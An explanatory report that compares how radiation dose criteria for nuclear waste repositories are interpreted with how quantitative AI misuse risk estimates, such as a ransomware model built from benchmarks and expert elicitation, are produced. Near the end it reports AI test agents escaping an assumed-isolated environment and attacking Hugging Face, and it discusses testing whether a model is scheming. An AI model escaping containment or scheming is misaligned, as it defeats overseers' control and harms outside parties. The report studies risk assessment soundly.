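According to EPA, a 2001 guide on spent fuel from Finland's regulator, STUK, limited the dose to 0.1 mSv a year for as long as assessors could adequately predict people's exposure, and for at least several thousand years. For later periods, it limited the release of radionuclides to the environment instead. The guide, which STUK has since replaced, therefore didn't require comparing a far-future person's dose with a limit.

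In the earlier iodine example, a release of 1,000,000 Bq a year would give a dose of either 7 or 66 per cent of a 0.1 mSv limit, depending on the size of the well. Suppose a regulator instead limited the release of iodine-129 to 10,000,000 Bq a year, an invented figure. The same release would then be 10 per cent of the limit with either well.

The assumptions about wells and diets have not gone away entirely. A regulator still has to decide how many becquerels of iodine should count the same as one becquerel of plutonium. One way to combine the limits is to add up the share of each that the repository uses:

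Σ_i r_i / L_i ≤ 1

Here r_i is the yearly release of radionuclide i and L_i is its limit. If the regulator chose each limit by dividing a target dose D₀ by the biosphere factor b_i, so that L_i = D₀ / b_i, the condition becomes

Σ_i r_i × b_i ≤ D₀

This is a dose limit with fixed biosphere factors. The regulator sets the assumptions about the surface before any application, and the applicant can't change them. This prevents the applicant from choosing flattering assumptions about the surface, but it also means the calculation can't account for unusual features of the site, such as the peat bog at SFR.

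France has combined features of the Swedish and American approaches. EPA cites a 1991 French rule that set a limit of 0.25 mSv a year for at least 10,000 years and kept the same number as a "reference value" after that.

### One dose under four sets of criteria

In the earlier example, a repository has a calculated peak dose of 0.4 mSv a year at 300,000 years. We assume here that this dose is certain to occur.

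| Criteria | Early period | At 300,000 years | What 0.4 mSv would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Yucca Mountain) | 0.15 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year, as a firm limit | Below the limit |
| Sweden | Risk of 1 in a million a year | Same number, without a strict comparison | About 29 times the criterion; the applicant explains the cause and reports possible improvements |
| Finland (2001 guide) | 0.1 mSv a year | Limits on releases | The dose does not decide |
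| United Kingdom (HPA advice) | Risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | Same number, applied more flexibly | About 2.4 times the constraint; the applicant re-examines the case or adds evidence |

The United States has the loosest dose limit but applies it most strictly. Sweden has the tightest, but its regulator, SSM, does not use it as a pass-fail test this far in the future. A reader who knew only that one repository had "met the national criterion" and another had "exceeded" it would therefore learn very little about which was better.

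### Is "indicator" an escape clause?

Calling a calculated dose an "indicator" could let an applicant accept a low result and dismiss a high one. If the dose is 0.01 mSv, the applicant presents it as proof of safety. If it is 2 mSv, the applicant says that the figure only illustrates one possible future and shouldn't be taken literally. The calculation is not a test if no result can count against the application.

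An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose companies apply to build 100 repositories, 50 good and 50 poor. The assessment passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones. If every failure leads to rejection, the regulator approves 45 good repositories and 10 poor ones. If applicants explain away 80 per cent of their failures, the regulator approves 49 good repositories and 42 poor ones. The share of poor repositories among those approved rises from 18 to 46 per cent, although the assessment hasn't changed.

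The guidance allows this. EPA quotes the ICRP's 1998 recommendations, which call for "some allowance" if the calculated dose or risk exceeds the constraint far in the future. The ICRP insists that this allowance treats uncertainty adequately and does not reduce the protection of future generations. HPA's advice and SSM's interpretation of its criterion for times beyond 100,000 years also let a regulator approve a repository whose calculated dose or risk exceeds the specified value.

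Regulators can reply that they, not the applicant, write the test, and that they write it before seeing the result. NAS wanted the rules for assessing compliance set before licensing began. EPA therefore fixed the end of the assessment at exactly a million years. It admits that nobody can know how long the site will stay stable, but it did not want the parties to argue endlessly over whether a late peak in dose counts.

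The American rules also make many choices for the applicant. EPA defines the exposed person as someone who lives like the present residents of Amargosa Valley and receives a dose at the high end for that community. The Commission specifies the future climate. The applicant must include every event with a probability of at least 1 in 100 million a year, unless leaving it out would not significantly change the results.

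Assessors can still miss a problem when they follow a fixed convention. EPA lets the applicant judge whether an event or process is significant by its effect in the first 10,000 years, and some commenters feared that this would exclude slow processes that matter later. EPA therefore requires assessors to include general corrosion, which is certain to happen but matters more at later times, along with earthquakes, volcanic activity and climate change. This requirement covers only the slow processes that EPA and NAS thought of, so a process like the disputed reaction between copper and water could be missed if it had little effect in the first 10,000 years and nobody had listed it.

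The other part of the reply is that repositories often pass by a wide margin. A dose of 0.01 mSv would stay below 0.3 mSv even if the assumptions together made it 20 times too low, so it is hard to call that result an escape. The reply is weaker when the margin is smaller. SFR's total risk is below the Swedish criterion by a factor of only 2.3, while the dose from molybdenum-93 alone varies over a factor of 30. The total already averages over that variation, so the margin only has to cover errors that SKB's calculations leave out. A factor of 2.3 is still small for that purpose, unless SKB's cautious assumptions mean the true margin is larger.

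### Testing the reply on the looser American limit

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the American rule, because an applicant can fail it at any time up to a million years. The claim that regulators set criteria before they see results fits the rule less well. The Department of Energy issued its environmental impact statement, which had to include doses up to the peak, in February 2002. It applied for a licence in June 2008, and EPA issued the final rule at the end of that September. Calculations for the site already existed when EPA chose the later limit. This doesn't prove that EPA fitted the limit to them. Between the proposal and the final rule, it cut the limit by more than two-thirds and replaced the median with the mean, which extreme results can push upwards.

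EPA's main reason for a higher later limit is that models can't distinguish small differences in dose so far ahead. It says a limit of 0.15 mSv after hundreds of thousands of years would therefore not be meaningfully more protective than a higher one. But if a model can't separate 0.15 mSv from 1 mSv, it also can't show that a calculated dose of 0.7 mSv is below 1 mSv. The argument weakens any limit that far ahead, including EPA's own.

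Uncertainty also doesn't determine whether the limit should be stricter or looser. One respondent to the British consultation wanted designers to meet a much stricter level at closure, so that growing uncertainty would not raise the risk above 1 in a million by the end of a million years. HPA rejected this because its criterion already applies at all times and because more uncertainty doesn't always mean more risk. For the same reasons, more uncertainty doesn't automatically justify a higher dose limit.

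EPA has a better argument for a higher limit, which is that the dose calculation may be too cautious. EPA assumes the exposed person is wherever and whenever the groundwater contamination is greatest. Robert Fri, who chaired the NAS committee, told the Senate in 2006, speaking for himself, that keeping this assumption while extending the period to a million years "runs the risk of excessive conservatism", and that a higher limit was one way to compensate. This is a reasonable defence of some increase, but Fri gave no opinion on how large it should be.

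Another objection is that EPA gave Yucca Mountain the whole 1 mSv, which the ICRP meant as a limit on a person's total exposure to all regulated sources, apart from medical treatment and work. Regulators usually give each source only a share, to leave room for others that may be built later. EPA's reasons were that other sources in the area are negligible today and that assessors normally assume present conditions. Assessors treat diets the same way, but the number of new sources in the next million years is more like the rate of drilling, which has no natural limit.

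EPA also gives a reason for the higher later limit that is unrelated to uncertainty. It says that it is unrealistic to expect a site to perform better after its barriers have failed than while they still work, and that the possibility of doses above 0.15 mSv has always been implicit in geological disposal. This is a reason to expect higher doses later, which the higher limit then allows. At EPA's coefficient of 5.75 per cent per sievert, the early limit corresponds to a yearly risk of fatal cancer of 8.6 in a million, and the later limit to 57.5 in a million.

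EPA warns against taking that second figure literally and calls the protection of early and late generations "comparable, if not identical". But by the same indicator, the standard for later generations is more than six times looser. EPA is entitled to choose a looser standard, since NAS left the matter to social judgement, but reading doses as indicators doesn't require one. Regulators could keep 0.15 mSv and apply it less strictly, as France did with its own number.

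The reply therefore only partly answers the escape-clause objection. The American approach gives the applicant less room to explain away a bad result, but it applies unequal standards. The Swedish approach keeps the standard equal and relies on SSM to take a late excess over the limit seriously. The duty to report causes and improvements helps, because a reviewer can check whether the applicant has carried it out. It would help more if SSM also said in advance how large an excess would be unacceptable whatever the explanation.

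### Signs of misuse

Reviewers can look for several signs that somebody is using an indicator for more than it can support. The most obvious is a count of deaths. Suppose that a repository gives 10 million people 0.001 mSv a year each for 100,000 years. At 5.7 per cent per sievert, the sum is

10,000,000 × 0.000001 Sv × 100,000 × 0.057 per Sv = 57,000 deaths

An opponent could put that number in a headline, while a supporter could assume 1,000 people and 1,000 years and get 0.06 deaths. Both calculations use the same dose per person and differ only in the assumed population and period. HPA shares the ICRP's objection to such sums. But totals over shorter periods have a legitimate use. SSM wants the collective dose from releases in the first thousand years, summed over 10,000 years, so that applicants can compare sites and types of repository.

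A reviewer should also be suspicious if an applicant treats a narrow pass as decisive, or if an opponent does the same with a narrow failure. A mean dose of 0.97 mSv meets the American limit and 1.03 mSv does not. The law may require the regulator to treat the two differently, but they are equivalent as evidence about the repository. The reviewer can vary one or two conventions within reasonable bounds and see whether the dose stays on the same side of the limit.

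Changes made after a failure are harder to judge, because some of them are good science. HPA expressly lets an applicant reconsider whether a calculation was too cautious. SKB's new data on plants halved the calculated dose from chlorine-36, and the company should not ignore them. But if applicants look for errors only after a bad result, they correct the mistakes that made the dose too high and leave those that made it too low. The final figures are then too low on average, even if every correction is right.

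A reviewer can compare the versions of an assessment and check whether the applicant also applied each change to the designs that had passed. In Sweden, changes to the description of the exposed group deserve particular attention because the risk limit depends on the group's size. Suppose an applicant calculates a risk of 5 in a million for a village, then decides that only one household would use the contaminated well. The allowed risk rises from 1 to 10 in a million, so a design that failed now passes. The new description may be correct, but the applicant should have evidence for it that is independent of the result.

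Finally, an applicant may use a small dose as an excuse not to improve the design. HPA refused to name a dose below which optimisation can stop, though it wanted the effort to be proportionate to the risk. SSM goes further by requiring the best available technique, meaning the most effective measure that doesn't cost an unreasonable amount. SSM puts this requirement ahead of optimisation based on calculated risks when the two conflict, and gives it more weight when those risks are very uncertain.

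The two approaches could lead to different decisions about repairing SFR's 1BMA vault. Without the repair, the highest dose would rise by only about 5 per cent and the total risk would stay below the Swedish criterion. Under HPA's advice, an applicant might argue that such a small gain doesn't justify much effort. Under SSM's, the applicant would have to show that the repair was unreasonably expensive or that something else would work better. In either case, the reviewer needs to see which improvements the applicant considered, what they would cost and why it rejected them, because a low dose doesn't show any of this.

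## Producing a quantitative risk estimate for an AI system

Analysts calculate the risk from an AI system through a chain of steps, much as repository assessors calculate a radiation dose. They start with what the system can do and work towards the harm that people might do with its help. They take many of their numbers from specialists' judgement because the path from an AI system to a victim depends mostly on human decisions, whereas physics and chemistry govern much of the path from buried waste to a well.

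*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) follows an international safety standard in defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The paper observes that most published estimates measure only capabilities, meaning what a system can do in tests. A high score on a hacking test is like a large inventory of radionuclides in a repository, because neither is enough to determine the harm. The harm from hacking also depends on who uses the system, against whom, and how well the victims defend themselves.

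The most developed public method comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber-attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, lists both among the few publications that form a methodological foundation for the field.

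### Six steps

The result of the method is the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack:

Risk = N × A × P × H

Here N is the number of groups that attempt the attack, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success, in dollars.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method, and consulted four cybersecurity experts to narrow the list. They favoured attacks that have been common and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power grid. They also left out attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference. Their nine scenarios therefore aren't a fair sample of cybercrime, and an average over them would probably overstate how much AI helps criminals in general.

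In the second step, analysts split each scenario into the four factors and divide P into the stages of an attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 groups, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. An attempt succeeds only if every included stage does, so P is the product of the stages' probabilities of success, each given success at the stage before.

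The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk in a world where attackers get no significant help from AI. Analysts need it to measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases an actor's chance of causing harm or the amount of harm caused. They then choose measurable indicators of an AI system's ability, ask experts how each level of ability would affect the factors, and combine the answers in a simulation.

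### A baseline for ransomware

One of the nine models covers a criminal group of about ten people that attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies secret.

To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 crews that rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that a third of these are ten-person groups, and rounded the result to 200. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the groups attack firms of this size, 40 per cent both steal and encrypt data, and 29 per cent break in through software flaws:

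200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 = 9.3, or about 10 groups

The 29 per cent comes from an industry survey. The figure for stealing and encrypting was the most usable of several conflicting ones, and the "third" is a guess. The range is wide as a result, from 1 group at the 5th percentile to 40 at the 95th.

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. The working time of ten people allows about 150, past successes per criminal imply about 350, and the income a group needs to stay together implies about 400. They settled on 200, giving the most weight to working time. The two higher figures assume that about 10 per cent of attempts succeed, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4 per cent. At that rate, the same reasoning would give about 550 and 625 attempts, both above the 500 they use as their 95th percentile.

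The success rate comes from nine stages. Two earlier ones, scouting for targets and preparing tools, have a probability of 100 per cent.

| Stage | Most likely probability | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
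| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 80% | 60–90% |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4 per cent. For the harm, Murray and colleagues assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, and that recovery costs $650,000 whether or not they pay:

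0.3 × $550,000 + $650,000 = $815,000, or about $0.8 million

The $550,000 is itself an inference. A survey gave a typical payment of $106,000, and Murray and colleagues multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. The baseline risk is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

This corresponds to 128 successful attacks. Murray and colleagues checked whether this was plausible by comparing it with the total ransoms that criminals collect. If all such criminals earned as much per person as these groups, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. A firm that traces cryptocurrency payments put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The check is rough, but repository assessors have no comparable check for a far-future dose.

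### From a test score to a change in risk

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They examined more than 20 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or another AI system marked the answers.

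They then assigned one benchmark to each factor that AI might change. They used BountyBench for breaking in, running code, gaining administrator rights, and the number of groups and attempts. They used Cybench for moving between machines, encryption, negotiating the ransom, and the harm from each attack. Some of these pairings are weak. Cybench was chosen for movement between machines mainly because a few of its tasks involve several servers. Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations, and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either.

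The method also requires ranking the tasks by difficulty, so that analysts can describe a system by the hardest task it can do. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task. BountyBench has no reliable ranking, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank its 47 tasks in four ways, merged the lists, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

Real systems don't solve tasks in that order. The best system with published BountyBench results had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Murray and colleagues added the ranks to get 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks from the bottom whose ranks add up to no more than that:

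1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those fourteen, along with three harder ones. A system that can do a few difficult things may pose a different danger from one that can do many easy things, but this procedure can give both the same score.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Because no data connect a benchmark score to the success of real attacks, the method relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and describe the nine who agreed to take part as a convenience sample. These nine worked only on the ransomware model.

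For each factor, the experts considered a criminal group with access to an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert made 50 such judgements, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their answers in an online workshop run by people with a record of accurate forecasting, and then revised them alone. Stages with a baseline probability of 85 per cent or more kept their baseline values, to save work.

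The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Part of the difference may be arithmetical, because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, can't exceed 100 per cent.

They disagreed about whether AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Some expected it to, because it would do the technical work for them. Others thought the real obstacle was getting accepted by a criminal organisation, one of which had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Many found it hard to infer anything about ransom negotiation from a coding test, since a system trained to program well may be no better at persuading people.

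Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as people might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. These checks measure only consistency, and all nine experts could agree and still be wrong.

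The process takes weeks or months for a single risk model, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate the experts for the other eight. They gave it five roles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, which allowed a comparison with human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less, which may only be because the same language model produced them all.

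### The spread of the result

Every factor has a range, so the product has one too. The yearly harm would be about $29,000 if every baseline factor were at its 5th percentile and about $16 billion if every one were at its 95th. Neither is a sensible estimate, because all the errors would have to go in the same direction, as they do when a dose calculation combines many cautious assumptions.

Murray and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation instead. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Keeping to one expert per run preserves the link between that person's answers, since somebody who expects many new attackers may also expect them to do more damage. The simulated experts' answers gave these results for the ransomware model:

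| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that can do all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. The row is also a year old, and it probably understated the best systems even in 2025, because nobody had updated the public BountyBench scores for the newest systems.

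The $103 million with AI looks almost the same as the $102 million without it, but they are different kinds of figure. The baseline is a product of most likely values, while the other is the peak of a simulated distribution. When ranges are lopsided, these can differ widely. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest possible ones. If the number of groups were most likely 10 but could lie anywhere from 1 to 40, the mean would be 13.5. To measure uplift, they therefore divided the simulated mean with AI by the simulated mean without it.

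The choice of experts affected that ratio more than anything in the table did. The most likely harm less than doubles between the two levels of AI, but replacing the simulated experts with human ones could make the estimated increase over the baseline more than ten times as large.

A simulation can also leave out links between factors. Suppose each group carries out one successful attack. In half of all possible futures there are 5 groups and each attack costs $0.4 million, while in the other half there are 15 groups and each attack costs $1.2 million. Multiplying the average number of groups, 10, by the average cost per attack, $0.8 million, gives $8 million. The true average is $10 million, because the high values occur together. Touzet and colleagues criticise published attempts at quantification because they tend to leave out such dependencies.

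### Comparing the nine models

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the calculated fall in risk came from the way the language model represented uncertainty. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, and removing a long upper tail lowers the mean even if nothing else changes.

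Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. Because the factors multiply, they used logarithms. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the harm would rise eightfold, and the shares would be

ln 2 / ln 8 = 1/3 for the attackers

ln 4 / ln 8 = 2/3 for the chance of success

No single factor was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. Neither amateurs nor experienced attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

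### Orders of magnitude instead of dollars

The other main approach adapts probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers in those industries try to list every credible way an accident could happen. They may work forwards from an initial fault through the safety systems that could stop it, or backwards from the accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They then give each branch a probability.

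*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a method that Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted for AI, in which assessors place each risk in a band that spans orders of magnitude instead of giving it a precise probability. For example, they might estimate that an event has a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would kill between 100 and 1,000 people. The expected toll would then be between 0.01 and 1 death a year.

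Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than a figure such as $103 million. If each band covered a factor of ten, the range for the ransomware model with 2025 AI would overlap four bands. But bands can hide a change that matters. The estimate of the most likely harm rises from $103 million with 2025 AI to $196 million with the more capable system. Both figures would fall in the band from $100 million to $1 billion, so an assessor who used only the bands would record no increase.

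Other researchers attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case. In a long case, small doubts about each claim add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true and each is 99 per cent certain, the conclusion is only about 82 per cent certain. The claims are also seldom independent, since one mistaken belief about how an AI system works could undermine several at once.

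### What developers and regulators use

AI developers mostly manage these risks with thresholds stated in words. In their safety frameworks, they say they will take certain precautions if a system reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as "low".

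Murray and colleagues object that thresholds of this kind do not measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much a precaution reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Verbal ratings are also ambiguous, since one reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most company frameworks. As Touzet and colleagues note, it calls on developers who sign it to model systemic risks, meaning society-wide risks. But it accepts estimates in words as well as numbers, so a signatory can comply without calculating a probability. Nuclear regulation is more demanding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

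Touzet and colleagues describe one way to bring AI regulation closer to this. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The choice of limits would be political. Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. They doubt that developers can offer such guarantees for current AI systems, because nobody designed the systems' inner workings piece by piece.

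### What the numbers are for

Murray and colleagues say that their results are illustrative and "should not be interpreted as a forecast or a prediction" of real risk in the coming years. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions without further validation. They think the figures can still help people set priorities, such as which stage of an attack to defend first or which new benchmark would reduce the most uncertainty. They also hope that policymakers will eventually use such estimates to set limits on expected harm, which would depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

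Critics can find exactly where they disagree with a quantitative estimate if its working is published, which they can't do with a risk described only as "low". The mismatch between a 10 per cent and a 6.4 per cent success rate is visible only because Murray and colleagues published their working.

The figures also cover a narrower case than the phrase "the risk from an AI system" suggests. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the system's abilities, as if it had no safeguards. If safeguards kept out nine attackers in ten, most of the uplift would disappear. The models also keep the victims' defences fixed while the attackers improve, although firms could use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. Both assumptions raise the estimate, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers it, and the models cannot show which effect is larger.

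### Asking the experts directly

The main criticism of the method is that experts answer the wrong question. Benchmarks are poor proxies for the stages of an attack, and knowing only that a system can solve a certain puzzle gives an expert little basis for an estimate. Critics would rather describe the system in full, including how it behaved in trials, and ask experts how much harm they expect it to cause in a year.

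Experts who answer that question can allow for things the formula leaves out. If ransomware became twice as profitable, more criminals would take it up. Firms would then spend more on defence, and a government might intervene if the losses grew large enough. Each of these reactions could change the total more than a careful estimate of one stage would. Critics also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree about every stage but would still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages fit together, and the modellers settle that dispute by using their own formula.

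Supporters reply that narrow questions are easier to answer well. Some older research on elicitation found that people estimate a quantity better when they break it into parts, though it did not test models of this kind. Experts who answer one broad question may also have different attacks in mind, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. And a firm could not use a single total to decide whether to spend money on patching software or protecting backups.

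The last reply is a convincing reason to use the method to find out where risk comes from, but it doesn't show that multiplying the parts gives a better total. The supporters accept that the fixed formula is a weakness, and would like to collect both broad and narrow estimates and use the broad ones to correct the narrow ones. Ransomware losses occur every year, so researchers could test the method directly. They could ask one group of experts to estimate next year's losses and another to estimate the separate factors, then see which answer was closer.

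## Whether AI risk estimates can be read as comparative indicators

Murray and colleagues say that their ransomware figures are not forecasts but can help people decide what to defend first. The ICRP wants regulators to read doses calculated for the far future in much the same way. AI researchers have borrowed much from the nuclear industry, mostly from reactor safety, but nobody seems to have proposed repository doses as a model for reading AI risk estimates. The comparison is therefore this report's own argument, and it holds only in part.

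### Why a comparison can be sounder than a total

An estimate of AI risk may depend more on what the analyst believed beforehand than on any test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. The developer runs a test whose reassuring result is ten times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. One analyst thought beforehand that the probability of scheming was 50 per cent, and another thought it was 5 per cent. After the test, their estimates are

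odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 10, or 9.1 per cent

odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 190, or 0.5 per cent

The two answers differ by a factor of 17, although both analysts saw the same result. But both agree that the test cut the odds tenfold, and that it was more informative than a test that would have cut them only fourfold. A developer can choose between the two tests without knowing which analyst started from the better guess, but needs to know how much each test would cut the odds, which is also hard to establish.

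In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic use of probabilities to study reactor safety. Critics attacked its numbers, and in 1979 the Commission rejected some of its findings. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, developed from such minor events. A single accident can't confirm a ranking, but this one suggests that a study can help show which risks deserve attention even when its totals are disputed.

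AI analysts could also borrow the idea of a reference biosphere, in which assessors assume the same future surface conditions so that they can compare repositories. They could agree on a standard set of attackers, with fixed skills, budgets, tools and targets, and use it for every model and safeguard. If a safeguard changes only the probability of success in the ransomware formula, the other three factors cancel when the analyst divides the harm with the safeguard by the harm without it. Cutting the probability from 6.4 to 3.2 per cent halves the harm whether there are 10 groups or 40. The number of groups does matter if the safeguard also discourages some of them from trying.

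An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, resembles a closed repository because its developer can't recall it. Any protection has to be in place before release, so the developer has good reason to compare options in advance. The resemblance is imperfect because people who have the model can deliberately retrain it to remove its safeguards, while the drillers in a repository assessment breach the repository by accident. A model available only through the developer's servers is more like a repository under direct oversight, since the developer can monitor its use and withdraw it.

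### Choosing between two safeguards

Suppose novices cause 6 units of expected harm a year with the help of an AI system, and experts cause 4. The developer can adopt only one of two safeguards. One halves the novices' chance of success, and the other halves the experts'.

No safeguard: 6 + 4 = 10

Halving novice success: 3 + 4 = 7

Halving expert success: 6 + 2 = 8

The novice safeguard is better. If the analyst had overestimated the danger from both groups tenfold, the true totals would be 0.7 and 0.8, and the order would be the same. But suppose the analyst was right about the experts, while novices really cause only 3 units.

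Halving novice success: 1.5 + 4 = 5.5

Halving expert success: 3 + 2 = 5

Now the expert safeguard is better. The choice depends only on which group causes more harm, and the two safeguards tie when both groups cause 4 units of harm. An analyst who estimates the novices' harm at between 5 and 20 units can recommend the novice safeguard despite the fourfold uncertainty, but an analyst whose range is 3 to 6 can't recommend either.

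The nine cyber-attack models don't establish whether novices or experts gain more from AI, so a developer choosing between safeguards might be unable to rank them even with a detailed model.

Research on repositories also gives a reason to doubt that comparisons are easy. Navarro (2025), in *Foundations of site selection procedures for deep geological repositories*, examines how a country can justify rejecting one possible site in favour of another. He concludes that safety comparisons tolerate less error than other uses of an assessment, and that deliberately cautious estimates are unsuitable for rejecting a site as less safe. Suppose a cautious analyst calculates a harm of 8 for option A and 5 for option B, and is sure that neither figure is too low. Both options are then below a limit of 10. But the true values might be 2 for A and 4 for B, and an analyst who chose B for its lower estimate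 would then be choosing the more harmful option.

Comparing two options is easier than testing one against a limit when the estimates for both share the same errors, and it can be harder when they don't. The estimates often share assumptions about the number of ransomware groups, but an assumption about how well a particular safeguard works applies to only one option.

### Months instead of millennia

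The ICRP treats calculated doses as indicators only when they lie more than several hundred years in the future. AI risk estimates usually cover a year or a few years, and even a forecast of human extinction by 2100 falls within the period for which the ICRP accepts dose as a measure of harm to health. AI analysts therefore can't use the ICRP's reason to justify reading their own estimates as indicators.

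AI estimates are uncertain for other reasons, such as the shortage of past cases and the speed at which AI systems change. These make the totals unreliable and can make comparisons unreliable too. For example, if criminals turn out to use AI mainly to write convincing emails rather than to find software flaws, a safeguard that blocks help with finding flaws becomes less valuable than one that blocks help with writing the emails.

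AI risk estimates cover a short period, so analysts can compare many of them with events. Money lost to ransomware is a direct measure of harm, whereas a radiation dose has to be converted into a risk of cancer. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that an international standard on risk assessment calls for comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. They explain that this is difficult for AI because the main public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and don't share a common format, and because developers disclose little about how people use their systems. The researchers who built the nine cyber-attack models plan to test them against real incidents but had not done so when they described the method's open problems.

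Analysts can sometimes test an assumption behind an AI risk estimate before they can test the estimate itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an environment assumed to be isolated got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents. Assessors of a waste repository have no comparable way to check the assumption that a tunnel seal will last 10,000 years.

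Checking forecasts against events works badly for rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, even when the true probability is one in a million. An examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better. A good record on elections is therefore almost no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

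AI risk estimates for extinction and other extreme outcomes resemble far-future doses in that nobody can check them, but this is because the events are rare, not because they are far in the future. Analysts can still check the early steps of a scenario against less extreme events, such as failed attacks and small accidents.

### A figure made of human choices

Under the ICRP's approach, the figure a regulator compares with the constraint excludes the probability that someone will drill into the repository. The regulator can still judge the slow release through the rock. An analyst estimating AI risk who applied the same rule to ransomware would have to remove the number of groups, the number of attempts and most of the factors that determine whether an attempt succeeds, leaving only the harm per successful attack.

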